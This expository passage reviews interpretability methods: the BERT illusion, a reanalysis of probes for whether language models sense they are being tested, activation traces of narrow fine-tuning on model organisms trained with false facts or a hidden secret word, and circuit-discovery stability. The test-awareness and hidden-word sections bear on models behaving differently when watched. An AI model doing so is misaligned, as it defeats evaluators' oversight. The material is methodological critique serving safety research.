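Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Each of the four collections occupies its own region, distinct enough that a simple classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from. Within a region, similar sentences are close together. The ten Quora questions furthest along some direction are therefore neighbours at one edge of the Quora region, so they often resemble one another.

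Similarly, the most north-easterly towns in France are in Alsace and have half-timbered houses, while those in Spain are on the Costa Brava and have fishing harbours. Someone who looked only at France might conclude that "north-east" means half-timbering.

The researchers distinguish three ways in which a model might represent a concept:

- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction attached, like the half-timbered houses.
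- A dataset-level concept has a direction, but only inside one region. House prices might rise steadily towards the north in one country and not in its neighbour.
- A global concept becomes more common along its direction from any starting point, as June days get longer the further north one goes in Europe.

To look for the second and third kinds, they took 915 words and word fragments that were common in all four collections. For each neuron, they sorted a collection's sentences by activation, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether each word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. A steady trend would occur by chance 1.7% of the time. In any single collection, 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed one, but only 1.9% did in all four. So more than nine in ten of the trends found in one collection did not hold in at least one of the others.

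The 1.9% is not just chance, because a coincidence in all four collections would be far rarer than in one. In about five-sixths of those pairs, the word's frequency also moved the same way in all four collections, whereas unrelated trends would agree only one time in eight. BERT therefore seems to have some global directions. Steady trends were most common for words such as "can", "is", "are" and "was", so the global concepts may be largely grammatical.

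The evidence that annotators were mostly seeing local concepts is weaker. If they were, the top sentences should be about as similar to one another as each is to its nearest neighbours in the full space. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured the overlap between these two sets of similarities on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.026 where annotators had seen a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. Both overlaps are tiny, and although the difference between them is statistically clear overall, it is not significant at the 5% level in either Wikipedia collection alone. Outlying sentences do not explain the illusion on Quora, where the most unusual 1% of questions filled 48% of the top-ten places but the illusion persisted without them. Annotators may explain some of it, since the most generous of the six reported nearly three times as many patterns per direction as the strictest.

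*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) instead attributes the BERT result to subtle polysemanticity, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Under this explanation, neuron 221 might really have several meanings, whereas under the geometric explanation it need not have any of them. The paper also demonstrates a separate illusion that can arise when researchers edit activations along a chosen set of directions, so researchers can still be misled when they intervene on a model rather than only observe it. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) extends the concern to simplified versions of a model.

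*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may escape the illusion. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token, which should behave more consistently than neurons in general, and its texts come from the Pile, a large dataset assembled from many smaller ones. Every set of top prompts included text from at least two of those smaller datasets. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. Two datasets also provide fairly little variety, and pooling them is a weaker test than the BERT study's, which ranked each collection separately and so could reveal a pattern that held in one collection but not in another.

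### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

A neuron already exists in the network, but researchers build a probe's direction from prompts they choose. The texts therefore matter both when researchers build the direction and when they score it. In an August 2026 preprint, Noël varied the prompts used to build the direction and kept the rest fixed.

He studied the evaluation-awareness probe, which contrasts prompts that announce a test with prompts that suggest ordinary use. To build one, a researcher averages the activations for each group at each layer and subtracts one average from the other, which gives a direction for each layer. The researcher then checks how well each direction separates 400 new items labeled "testing" or "deployment", measured by the probability that a random testing item lies further along the direction than a random deployment item. A useless direction gives 0.5, so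 the score is the distance from 0.5, above or below, at the layer where that distance is largest.

Researchers have compared such scores between models of different sizes, with conflicting results. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation awareness scales predictably in open-weights large language models*, reported that the score rises with size across 15 models. Manek (2026), in *Representational depth of evaluation awareness shifts with scale in open-weight language models*, found that the score fell as size increased across 11 models.

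Noël put identical task text inside all his wrappers, so his 36 pairs of an announcement and a description of ordinary use gave 36 directions for each model. His main experiment used four Qwen2.5 models, which have between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. Three of the pairs share one announcement, which describes a supervised trial with human overseers watching the transcript. They differ only in the description of ordinary use:

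| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a live task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who happened to write the first description would report that larger models are more aware of being tested, and one who wrote the third would report that they are less so. Of all 36 correlations, 21 were positive and 15 negative, and they ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. (The correlations are with the logarithm of the number of parameters.)

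With only four points per correlation, the changes of sign could be noise. Each of the six announcements gave both signs, depending on the description paired with it, but Noël notes that pure noise would produce this result 83% of the time. He divided the scoring items into two random halves and calculated the slopes separately on each. Wrapper pairs with steep slopes on one half tended to have them on the other, with a correlation of 0.87 after the standard correction for using half the items, so the slopes do depend on the wrappers. However, both halves used the same four models, and a pair that gives a rising score among these four might not do so among four others of the same sizes.

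The model accounts for only 0.8% of the variance in the score, and the interaction between model and wrapper accounts for much more. Agreement between wrapper pairs on how the four models rank was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings. In simulated experiments of the same shape with real differences between models, it was typically 0.74. With one wrapper pair, as in current practice, the generalizability coefficient is 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.54.

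### The direction itself changes

Noël also compared the directions, this time in ten models from four families. He measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions built from the same wrapper pair, but from different halves of the task items, had a cosine of 0.9995. Two directions built from different wrapper pairs had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

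Every item in a group has the same wrapper, so the 0.9995 is unsurprising. A single item is enough to recover nearly the whole direction, with a cosine of 0.99. Manek's prompts vary more in form, and a single item from them gave a cosine of only 0.14. A researcher who checks a probe by rebuilding it from fresh items in the same wrapper will almost always get a high cosine, but will learn very little about whether the direction stands for the concept.

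A cosine of 0.37 is much too low for the directions to be interchangeable, but it is higher than the near-zero cosine that two random directions would usually have in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. By Noël's calculation, 27% of the variance in the directions is common to all the wrapper pairs, 40% depends on the announcement and 32% on the description of ordinary use. The common part could be a representation of being tested or of something else that all six announcements share, and the experiment does not show which.

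### Choices that published methods leave out

Even with the wrappers fixed, a researcher trying to repeat a published study has to make choices that its description leaves open. These include which layers count towards the maximum, whether the average over a prompt includes blank tokens and the marker that opens the text, whether to cut long prompts short, and which of two line-ending conventions to use. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with the published description. The choice between them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. At one point in his own project, a change in line endings reversed the sign of a main result.

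In a sense, these choices are also part of the panel, because they determine exactly what the model receives and which of its activations count. They are harder to notice than the wording of a wrapper. Readers may wonder whether a different wrapper would have changed the score, but few would think to ask the same about line endings.

### How well a meaningless direction scores

A score above zero suggests that the direction has picked up something about being tested. To check this, Noël built directions that could not have picked it up. Manek had released 204 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair differ only in the answer letter, and his direction is the average difference between their activations. Noël kept the prompts, the activations and the rest of the procedure the same, but randomly flipped the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. This removes whatever distinguished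 one side of the pairs from the other.

He did this for four models and two prompt layouts, because Manek's released code contains both layouts and does not record which produced the published numbers. Across these eight comparisons, the meaningless directions' average score ranged from 70% to 116% of the published value, and in two comparisons it was higher than the real direction's score. For the largest model, the published score was 0.190, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 under one layout and 0.203 under the other. One model beat the control by two standard deviations under the first layout and two others did so under the second, but no model did so under both.

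The scoring items explain much of this. The "testing" items are multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" items are real user requests, so they differ in ways unrelated to awareness. A classifier given only word counts separated them almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 where 0.5 is chance. It relied on words such as "choice" and "would" for one group and "write" and "message" for the other. A difference this pervasive shows up along many directions in the model's activations, including arbitrary ones. Taking the best of several dozen layers and counting separation in either direction as success raises the score further.

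The problem extends beyond evaluation awareness. Noël added a set of harmful and harmless instructions that researchers use to study refusal, bringing the total to 11 combinations of model and concept. Only three beat the control by two standard deviations. But the median margin was 1.8 standard deviations, so the count depends a good deal on the threshold, and the result doesn't show that the other eight directions contained nothing.

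The control resembles the random directions in the BERT study. In both cases, the researchers ran the same procedure on a direction with no meaning and got a result similar to the one that had looked meaningful.

### What the reanalysis leaves standing

Chaudhary and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.600 between score and model size, and this result held up in Noël's checks. Part of any score comes from picking the best layer, so Noël estimated that part for each model and subtracted it. It made up 30% of the typical score but hardly grew with model size, so the correlation fell only to 0.561. He could not run the stronger control with meaningless directions, because it would have needed the study's original contrasting prompts and new runs of 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The result also comes from a single wrapper pair.

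Manek's main claim, that the highest-scoring layer shifts in depth as models grow, held up less well. Many layers score almost as high as the best one, so a new sample of items moved the best layer by a median of 26% of the network's depth and by as much as 83%. Noël concludes that the depth may well shift with model size, but that this method cannot show it.

He attributes the two studies' disagreement about the sign to their wrappers, which goes somewhat beyond his evidence. His experiment shows that a change of wrapper could have produced the disagreement, and that is enough to make either sign unconvincing on its own. But the studies also used different models, as he acknowledges. He points out that both published correlations fall inside the range of his 36, but that range, −0.99 to +0.94, includes nearly every possible correlation. He also uses this overlap to answer the objection that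 he made his wrappers unusually varied and then measured the variety. A better answer is that he prints the wrappers used for the table, and they are the kind a researcher might easily write.

The Qwen models are a similar case. Chaudhary and colleagues left them out of their main analysis because the small ones scored unusually high, and cited reports that such models had seen benchmark questions during training. In Noël's experiment, the small Qwen2.5 models outscored the large ones under 18 of the 36 wrapper pairs. If the small models had memorised the questions, we would expect them to score high under any wrapper. Noël does not claim to know whether memorisation or the choice of wrapper explains the high scores, only that a test with a single wrapper could not distinguish the two.

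Noël's own figures depend on his models. This is a preprint by one author, and the main analysis of variance uses only four models. He later repeated the design on two more families:

| Family | Models | Correlations with size | Share positive | Variance due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% |

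In every family, both signs occur and the interaction between model and wrapper accounts for more of the variance than the model does. But the model's share is sixteen times larger in OLMo-2 than in Qwen2.5, and five wrapper pairs in six agree on the sign. Quoting the 0.8% as a fact about probes in general would repeat the mistake that the paper describes.

Noël tested a way of measuring models' sense of being tested. A model could well represent that it is being tested even if this score fails to measure how strongly it does so, so the paper also doesn't show that models lack this sense.

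### Traces of training on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) studies fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts, and safety researchers often use it to give a model a known peculiarity and then test whether their methods can find it. The study's 33 models were built on seven existing ones with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and they had four kinds of peculiarity. Twenty had learned a false fact from invented documents, for example about how to bake a cake. Six were trained on harmful advice on topics such as medicine or investment, six would play a guessing game while hiding a particular word, and one had developed a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers.

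The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through the model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the earlier middle-layer activations from the later ones and averaged the results over all the texts, which gave one average difference per position. They interpreted these differences in two main ways. First, they inserted a difference into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and noted which words it predicted. Between 20% and 80% of the top twenty words were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the type of peculiarity. Second, they added a difference to the model's activations while it answered unrelated requests. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply mentioned a cosy cat coffee.

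The BERT study showed that human readers can find patterns almost anywhere, so Minder and colleagues used an AI agent based on GPT-5 as the interpreter. The agent had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning, and a second model, which had the answer, graded the description from 1 to 5. For most of the fine-tuned models, a grade of 2 meant that the agent had found the broad topic, and a grade of 4 or more required specifics.

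| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The graders were language models, which did not always agree about which words were relevant, but the activation differences had an advantage with all three graders.

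The phrase "unrelated text" makes the finding sound a little stronger than it is. At the first few tokens, the model has processed almost no text, so the trace can hardly depend on it. Minder and colleagues also looked at positions up to the 128th, where the model has processed much more. The traces there were generally weaker and the agent's results more variable, but the traces still contained information about the fine-tuning. The web texts all came from a general collection of the kind used to train language models, and the researchers averaged over them, so the study doesn't show how strong the trace is on any single text or on a single type of text, such as computer code.

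Their explanation is overfitting. If every fine-tuning text is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by shifting its activations towards baking on every input. To test this, they replaced the component of the activations along the difference with its value in the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning texts got worse in all three models they tried. On ordinary web text, predictions improved in two models, as expected if the shift was making them worse there. They got slightly worse in the third, but almost any replacement of this kind disrupted that model.

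Minder and colleagues question how closely these models resemble ordinary ones. Developers usually fine-tune on varied material, for instance to turn a raw language model into a chat assistant, and the researchers found little or no trace of that sort of fine-tuning in the models they examined. Models trained for a somewhat broader field, such as a branch of science or medicine, fell in between. The researchers warn that a method may succeed on narrowly trained models because the task is artificially easy. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as the training allows. Adding even one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers the agent could no longer reliably name the topic. The added text also made some models less likely to learn the false fact.

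### Changing the model and keeping the text

In their fine-tuning study, Minder and colleagues compared two models on the same text. The other two studies compared different texts within one model, one with an evaluation-awareness probe and the other by ranking sentences by a neuron's activation. Anything that distinguishes the two kinds of text used for a probe can end up in the probe's direction, including phrases the researcher never thought about. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's on the same text removes whatever the text contributes equally to both, so only the extra training can account for what is left.

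The difference survived averaging over many texts because narrow training had shifted the model's activations in a similar way on nearly all of them. If fine-tuning had moved the activations one way on recipes and another way on legal contracts, the average could have been close to zero, so subtraction alone would not have been enough. When the researchers made the training more varied, the shift mostly disappeared. They therefore had a testable reason to expect this result to hold on texts that nobody had tried. There was no comparable reason to expect that neuron 221 would respond to songs outside Quora, or that one description of ordinary use would do as well as another.

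In the fine-tuning study, the researchers also knew what each model had learned, so they could check the agent's answers. An agent without the activation differences did much worse. Nobody knows the correct description of neuron 221 or the true level of a model's evaluation awareness. In those cases the only check was a comparison with meaningless directions, which did about as well.

The finding that held across texts did not hold across ways of training. Trott's result on attention heads, by contrast, held across training runs but came from a narrow set of texts.

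## Experiments on circuits across versions of one task

Researchers look for circuits by disabling parts of a model and checking whether a behaviour persists. As with any intervention, the result depends on the prompts, which are usually written to represent a single task, such as adding two numbers. In several recent experiments, researchers changed the version of the task, or only drew a new sample of prompts, and often got a different circuit.

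### How researchers find a circuit

Indirect object identification is a standard test case. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". To study how it does so, a researcher writes several hundred such sentences and pairs each with a corrupted version that lacks the clue needed to answer, for instance by replacing the second "John" with a third name.

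The researcher then treats the model as a graph. Its nodes are the model's components, mainly attention heads and the feedforward layers between them, and each connection carries the output of one component to a later one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters that much of this work still uses, has 32,491 connections. A model with 8 billion parameters has about a million.

Every connection gets a score on every prompt. Let Y be the model's preference for the right answer, such as the amount by which it scores "Mary" above "John". The researcher runs the sentence x normally, then runs it again with one connection e carrying the value it would have had on the corrupted sentence x′. The score is the difference:

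S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, with e set to its value on x′) − Y(x).

A large change means the connection matters for that sentence. Exact scores require a separate run for every connection, so most researchers estimate them from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the gradient at one point. A more reliable variant, EAP-IG, averages gradients at several points between the original sentence and the corrupted one.

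Next, the researcher averages each connection's scores over the dataset, ranks the connections and keeps the highest. The last step is to check the resulting circuit C for faithfulness on fresh prompts:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)].

Here m(G) is the average preference for the right answer in the full model, m(C) is the same average when everything outside the circuit carries values from the corrupted prompts, and m(∅) is the average when the whole model carries those values. If these are 4, 3.2 and 0, the faithfulness is 0.8, a common target. Faithfulness is above 1 if m(C) is higher than m(G), and below 0 if m(C) is lower than m(∅).

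The averaging step assumes that all the prompts share a mechanism. Suppose half of them depend on connection a and half on connection b, and each connection scores 1 where it matters and 0 elsewhere. Both average 0.5, so the researcher may well keep both and get one circuit containing a and b, although no prompt uses the two together. A third connection that matters for only 2% of prompts averages 0.02 and will probably be excluded.

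### One circuit for two tasks

To see whether this happens in real models, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed tasks. The tasks were indirect object identification, addition, sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of names) and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt might place a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to complete "Box D contains the". They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each only on the tasks it could do reliably.

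For each circuit they used 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of connections. These are the results for addition and entity binding in the Llama model, with EAP-IG scores and 200 test prompts per task:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

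The single-task circuits are almost useless on each other's task, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms to add numbers and to look up boxes. Yet the mixed circuit matches the addition circuit on addition and beats the entity-binding circuit on entity binding. Of its connections, 28% occur in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is essentially a combination of parts of the other two, which a researcher could not tell from its faithfulness scores alone.

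The prompts need not be split evenly between the tasks. When Rai and colleagues mixed indirect object identification (IOI) with sequence completion in GPT-2, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of a dedicated IOI circuit with only 30% of the prompts coming from IOI. In all ten combinations of model and task pair that they tried with EAP-IG, the circuit from an even mixture scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks.

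Results with the cruder EAP scores were less uniform. The same mixture of addition and entity binding gave a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so the procedure had in effect found one task and missed the other. Merged circuits appeared in seven of the nine pairs. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that circuit discovery can merge mechanisms without this showing in the faithfulness score, not that it always does.

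### Versions of the same task

Researchers rarely mix separate tasks such as addition and boxes by accident, but a dataset for one task could also be a mixture. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of their four tasks. Two versions might differ in difficulty (two people in the sentence or three), syntax (active or passive) or vocabulary (names such as Mary, or labels such as "Person X"). They found a circuit for each version and tested it on versions that differed in one of these ways.

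A circuit transfers to another version if it does about as well there as the circuit found on that version. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure when the shortfall exceeded the variation they got by resampling the test prompts, which was typically 0.056. Over the three models, they made 136 comparisons:

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
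| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One of the largest failures came from changing which box the prompt asks about. In the Qwen model, on lists of eight objects, the circuit found on prompts about the eighth object scored 0.93 on those prompts, while the circuit found on prompts about the first object scored 0.27 on them. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-object circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results give 0.80.) Most of the drop comes at the end of the list, since the first-object circuit still scored 0.68 on prompts about the seventh object. There was no loss in the other direction, where the eighth-object circuit outscored the first-object circuit on prompts about the first object.

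One-way transfer is hard to interpret because the mechanism for the eighth object might include everything needed for the first, or the two might be distinct mechanisms that share some parts. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the seven pairs that transfer neither way as their strongest evidence of different mechanisms within a task. In three of those pairs, one for each model, the change was from names to letter labels. In GPT-2, for example, the name circuit scored 0.56 on prompts with letters, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. On prompts with names, the letter circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit.

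In sequence completion, by contrast, the circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs. The task's three versions differed in how much of the preceding text the model had to match before it could pick the next name. A circuit can therefore transfer between versions of a task despite such differences.

The finding that fewer than a third of pairs transfer both ways is itself panel-relative, because the totals depend heavily on which versions the researchers wrote. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 comparisons, mostly because it has eight positions and seven list lengths to pair with one another. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transferred both ways, 16 one way and 4 neither way.

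A transfer can also fail by a very small margin. Two of the five addition pairs count as one-way, though no addition circuit fell more than about 0.03 short of the circuit it was compared with. Three of the seven pairs that failed in both directions exceeded the threshold by 0.02 or less in their better direction. The threshold also accounts only for the choice of test prompts. Rai and colleagues kept each circuit fixed when they calculated the threshold, so it leaves out how much the circuit would have changed if they had found it on a different 600 prompts of the same version.

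### Sorting the prompts before averaging

If averaging merges mechanisms, one remedy is to group the prompts first, as Rai and colleagues do. For each prompt, they list the connections that together make up 99% of its total score. They compress each list to 20 numbers and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar lists. They then find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

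The algorithm receives no task labels. On mixtures of two to four tasks, every group it formed in all three models still contained prompts from only one task.

The algorithm was less successful with versions of one task. For the seven pairs that transferred neither way, between 87 and 100% of the prompts fell into groups made up mostly of one version, compared with 50% for a random split. The circuits from these groups clearly divided the two versions between them in four of the seven pairs, while random groups showed a boundary in two. For pairs that transferred in one or both directions, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The researchers also gave the algorithm the number of versions, because the automatic rule for choosing the number of groups typically made ten when there were only two or three versions.

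Rai and colleagues treat each group as a hypothesis that its prompts share a mechanism. The groups depend on the clustering method, the number of groups and the accuracy of the input scores, so they need a test separate from the procedure that formed them.

### One circuit for each prompt

A researcher can also trace a separate circuit for every prompt instead of averaging over a dataset. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, do this by asking why each attention head attends where it does. They start from the heads that directly favour the correct answer. For each one, they split the input into contributions from earlier components along particular directions, and remove the most important contributions until the head no longer attends strongly to the same word. The removed contributions, which they call signals, become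 part of the circuit. They then repeat the process on the heads that sent those signals, working back through the model. The method doesn't need a corrupted partner for each prompt.

They applied it to indirect object identification, using prompts in 15 wordings and two name orders. In ABBA order, the receiver comes first ("Mary and John", then "John gave"). In BABA order, the giver comes first ("John and Mary", then "John gave"). They then clustered the circuits for different prompts by how much they had in common. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, one for each name order, and wording made little visible difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed a larger number of small clusters that followed the wording. A researcher who had varied only the wording would have thought the circuit was stable in GPT-2 small and unstable in Pythia-160M.

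Franco and colleagues also found why GPT-2's circuits differ. Head 9 in layer 9 copies the receiver's name to the output in both name orders, but it uses different signals to identify that name. In a BABA prompt about Jack and Kelly, in which Jack gives away a basketball, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. In an ABBA prompt, the receiver is the first item, so that signal would pick out the wrong person. The head relies instead on more general cues about parallel structure.

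A language model wrote these descriptions after reading texts on which each signal was strong, and another language model checked them against random texts. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 had a description that worked better than chance, compared with 50% in Pythia and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive, which seems right because the annotators in the BERT study easily found patterns in random directions.

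The head's changing inputs also affect how the transfer results should be read. In the experiments of Rai and colleagues, GPT-2's BABA circuit scored 0.55 on ABBA prompts, nearly as much as the ABBA circuit's 0.59, while the ABBA circuit scored only 0.52 on BABA prompts, where the BABA circuit scored 0.85. Their circuits are lists of connections, and the same connection can carry different signals on different prompts. Good transfer of such a circuit is therefore weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, and the BABA circuit's score on ABBA prompts does not establish that its mechanism covers both orders.

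The same distinction appears between languages. Franco and colleagues translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model used many of the same components across languages, but often with different signals. The circuits clustered first by name order and then, within each order, by language. More closely related languages also had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and distance in the language family tree. That figure comes from the six pairs among only four languages, and the researchers describe it too as only suggestive.

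### Drawing the prompts again

Before attributing a difference between circuits to the version of the task, one should know how much circuits differ when the version stays the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a circuit as an estimate computed from a sample and measure how much it varies.

They first computed exact connection scores in GPT-2 small. A connection's score typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. Because the scores are exact, this is real variation in how much the connection matters from one prompt to the next. With EAP, which approximates the scores using gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

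Averaging should remove much of this variation between prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of a twentieth of the mean. But the last step of circuit discovery uses the averages to include or exclude each connection, and when many connections have similar averages, a slight change in the data can change which ones are included.

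Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts of three simple language tasks 100 times, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.561 when they resampled prompts, about 0.79 when they generated new datasets, and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. They take this to mean that sampling noise disturbs the circuit more than modest changes in the kind of prompt do. The comparison with paraphrasing is rough because they did not paraphrase the prompts for one of the three tasks.

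Rai and colleagues found a median circuit overlap of 0.54 for pairs of task versions that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. When they split the prompts of a single version in half and found a circuit on each half, the overlap was 0.58. An overlap of 0.55 is therefore little evidence that two versions use substantially different circuits. Only the pairs that transferred neither way had a clearly lower overlap, and even theirs was far above the 0.026 expected for two random sets of connections.

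The choice of settings can matter more than the choice of prompts. In one of the Llama models, Méloux and colleagues looked for a circuit that completes a span of years with a later year. One combination of settings gave 28 connections and another gave 10, with an overlap of 0.086, or three shared connections. The two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. Size explains some of the difference between them, since a circuit of 10 connections cannot overlap one of 28 by more than 0.36, but seven of the smaller circuit's ten connections were absent from the larger one.

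One explanation is that the circuit is not identifiable, because several circuits can each produce the behaviour. Another is that the estimates are poor and better methods would converge. Méloux and colleagues say that their results fit the first explanation but do not prove it. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8. Their own average was 0.561.

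### What counts as the same circuit

An overlap figure also depends on what the researcher compares. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits from two models instead of two sets of prompts. Both models had the same design, with eight layers and about 416 million parameters, and had learned to write steps of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. One was an ordinary model, and the other was trained with 75% of its weights kept at zero.

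Sheng and Fu listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each model's circuit. On proofs that both models got right, the two lists had an overlap of 0.666. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because many heads had equal numbers of connections and the software broke these ties by taking the heads in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

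Suppose, for example, that two heads in each model clearly rank highest and two hundred others tie for the remaining eight places. If ties are broken by head number and the same heads are tied in both models, the same eight heads will fill those places. The two lists will then agree almost completely because of how the researchers numbered the heads.

They also compared groups of connections, sorted by layer and type. The overlap was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for groups drawn at random in proportion to their scores. Without that baseline, one might have reported a small shared core. High overlaps can also mislead. When they extracted a circuit twice from the same model, the groups overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but in the sparse model a random baseline gave 0.75 to 0.77. A fixed standard such as 0.8 therefore means little without the overlap expected by chance for that measure.

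Other conclusions from the same kind of extraction were more stable. Sheng and Fu ranked training histories by the size of the resulting circuits, and the order stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or changed how they represented attention heads. A ranking by size can hold even if the circuits contain different components each time, so it supports only a claim about size. Sheng and Fu end with a list of choices that authors should report.

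Their models also show that a circuit can underlie a very narrow behaviour. After the most successful training, the models solved 96% of proofs in the usual format, but only 3% when the goal came before the hypotheses and 0.5% with different distracting material. Whatever circuit produces the 96% is therefore not a circuit for proving things in general.

### What an intervention adds to a claim about scope

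Experiments on outputs alone would have missed most of these differences, because GPT-2 performs all three versions of the task about equally well. It gives the right answer on about 99% or more of the prompts in each name order, and on 99.8% of those with letter labels. When researchers disabled connections, they found that the circuit for names does not fully account for the answers about letters. This is useful for editing the model, because a change to the connections that matter for names may leave its behaviour on letters largely intact. An intervention can show that a claim about mechanism is narrower than the matching claim about behaviour.

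Testing a second version of a task can also show what a component is not needed for. Sheng and Fu identified components that belonged to the circuits for multi-step proofs but not to those for the single steps involved. When they disabled these components in the sparse model, accuracy on the longer proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single steps stayed at 99.5% or more. The single-step prompts make the claim much more specific, since general damage to the model would have lowered both accuracies. The wide range on the longer proofs shows that the components matter greatly for some of these tasks and very little for others.

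High faithfulness, however, does not show that the model has only one mechanism for a task. A faithfulness of 0.9 on one dataset means that the circuit is nearly sufficient for the average behaviour on that dataset. A circuit containing two mechanisms can also be sufficient if neither disrupts the other, as happened with the mixture of addition and entity binding. A circuit can also score high while leaving a mechanism out. If it fully reproduces the model's preference on 90% of prompts and not at all on the other 10%, and the prompts are otherwise alike, its faithfulness is 0.9, above the usual target of 0.8.

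To argue for a single mechanism, a researcher would need to measure faithfulness separately for different kinds of prompt and show that circuits found on each kind work on the others. Sequence completion meets this standard in three models, but only for three versions built from repeated lists of names. A further step would be to check that the connections carry the same signals. None of the models in these experiments has more than about 8 billion parameters. Méloux and colleagues found circuits less stable in their 1-billion-parameter models than in GPT-2 small, so there is little basis yet for assuming that larger models will have more stable circuits.

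## Behavioural clusters and the tests they must pass

Rai and colleagues grouped prompts as a step towards finding circuits, and they treated each group as a hypothesis. Other studies report the groups themselves as results, for example by concluding that a model has an evasive mode because one group of its responses is full of evasive answers. That group alone is poor evidence for the mode, because clustering algorithms return groups whether or not the data contain any.

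### How researchers make a cluster

The researcher turns each prompt, or the model's response to it, into a list of numbers, which might be a judge's ratings for hedging and politeness, or several thousand activations. The researcher then chooses a distance, a rule for measuring how far apart two lists are. An algorithm divides the items into groups whose members are close together. With k-means, the most familiar algorithm, the researcher sets the number of groups, k, in advance. The algorithm looks for the division with the smallest total squared distance between the items and the averages of their groups. Finally, someone reads a few members of each group and names the group.

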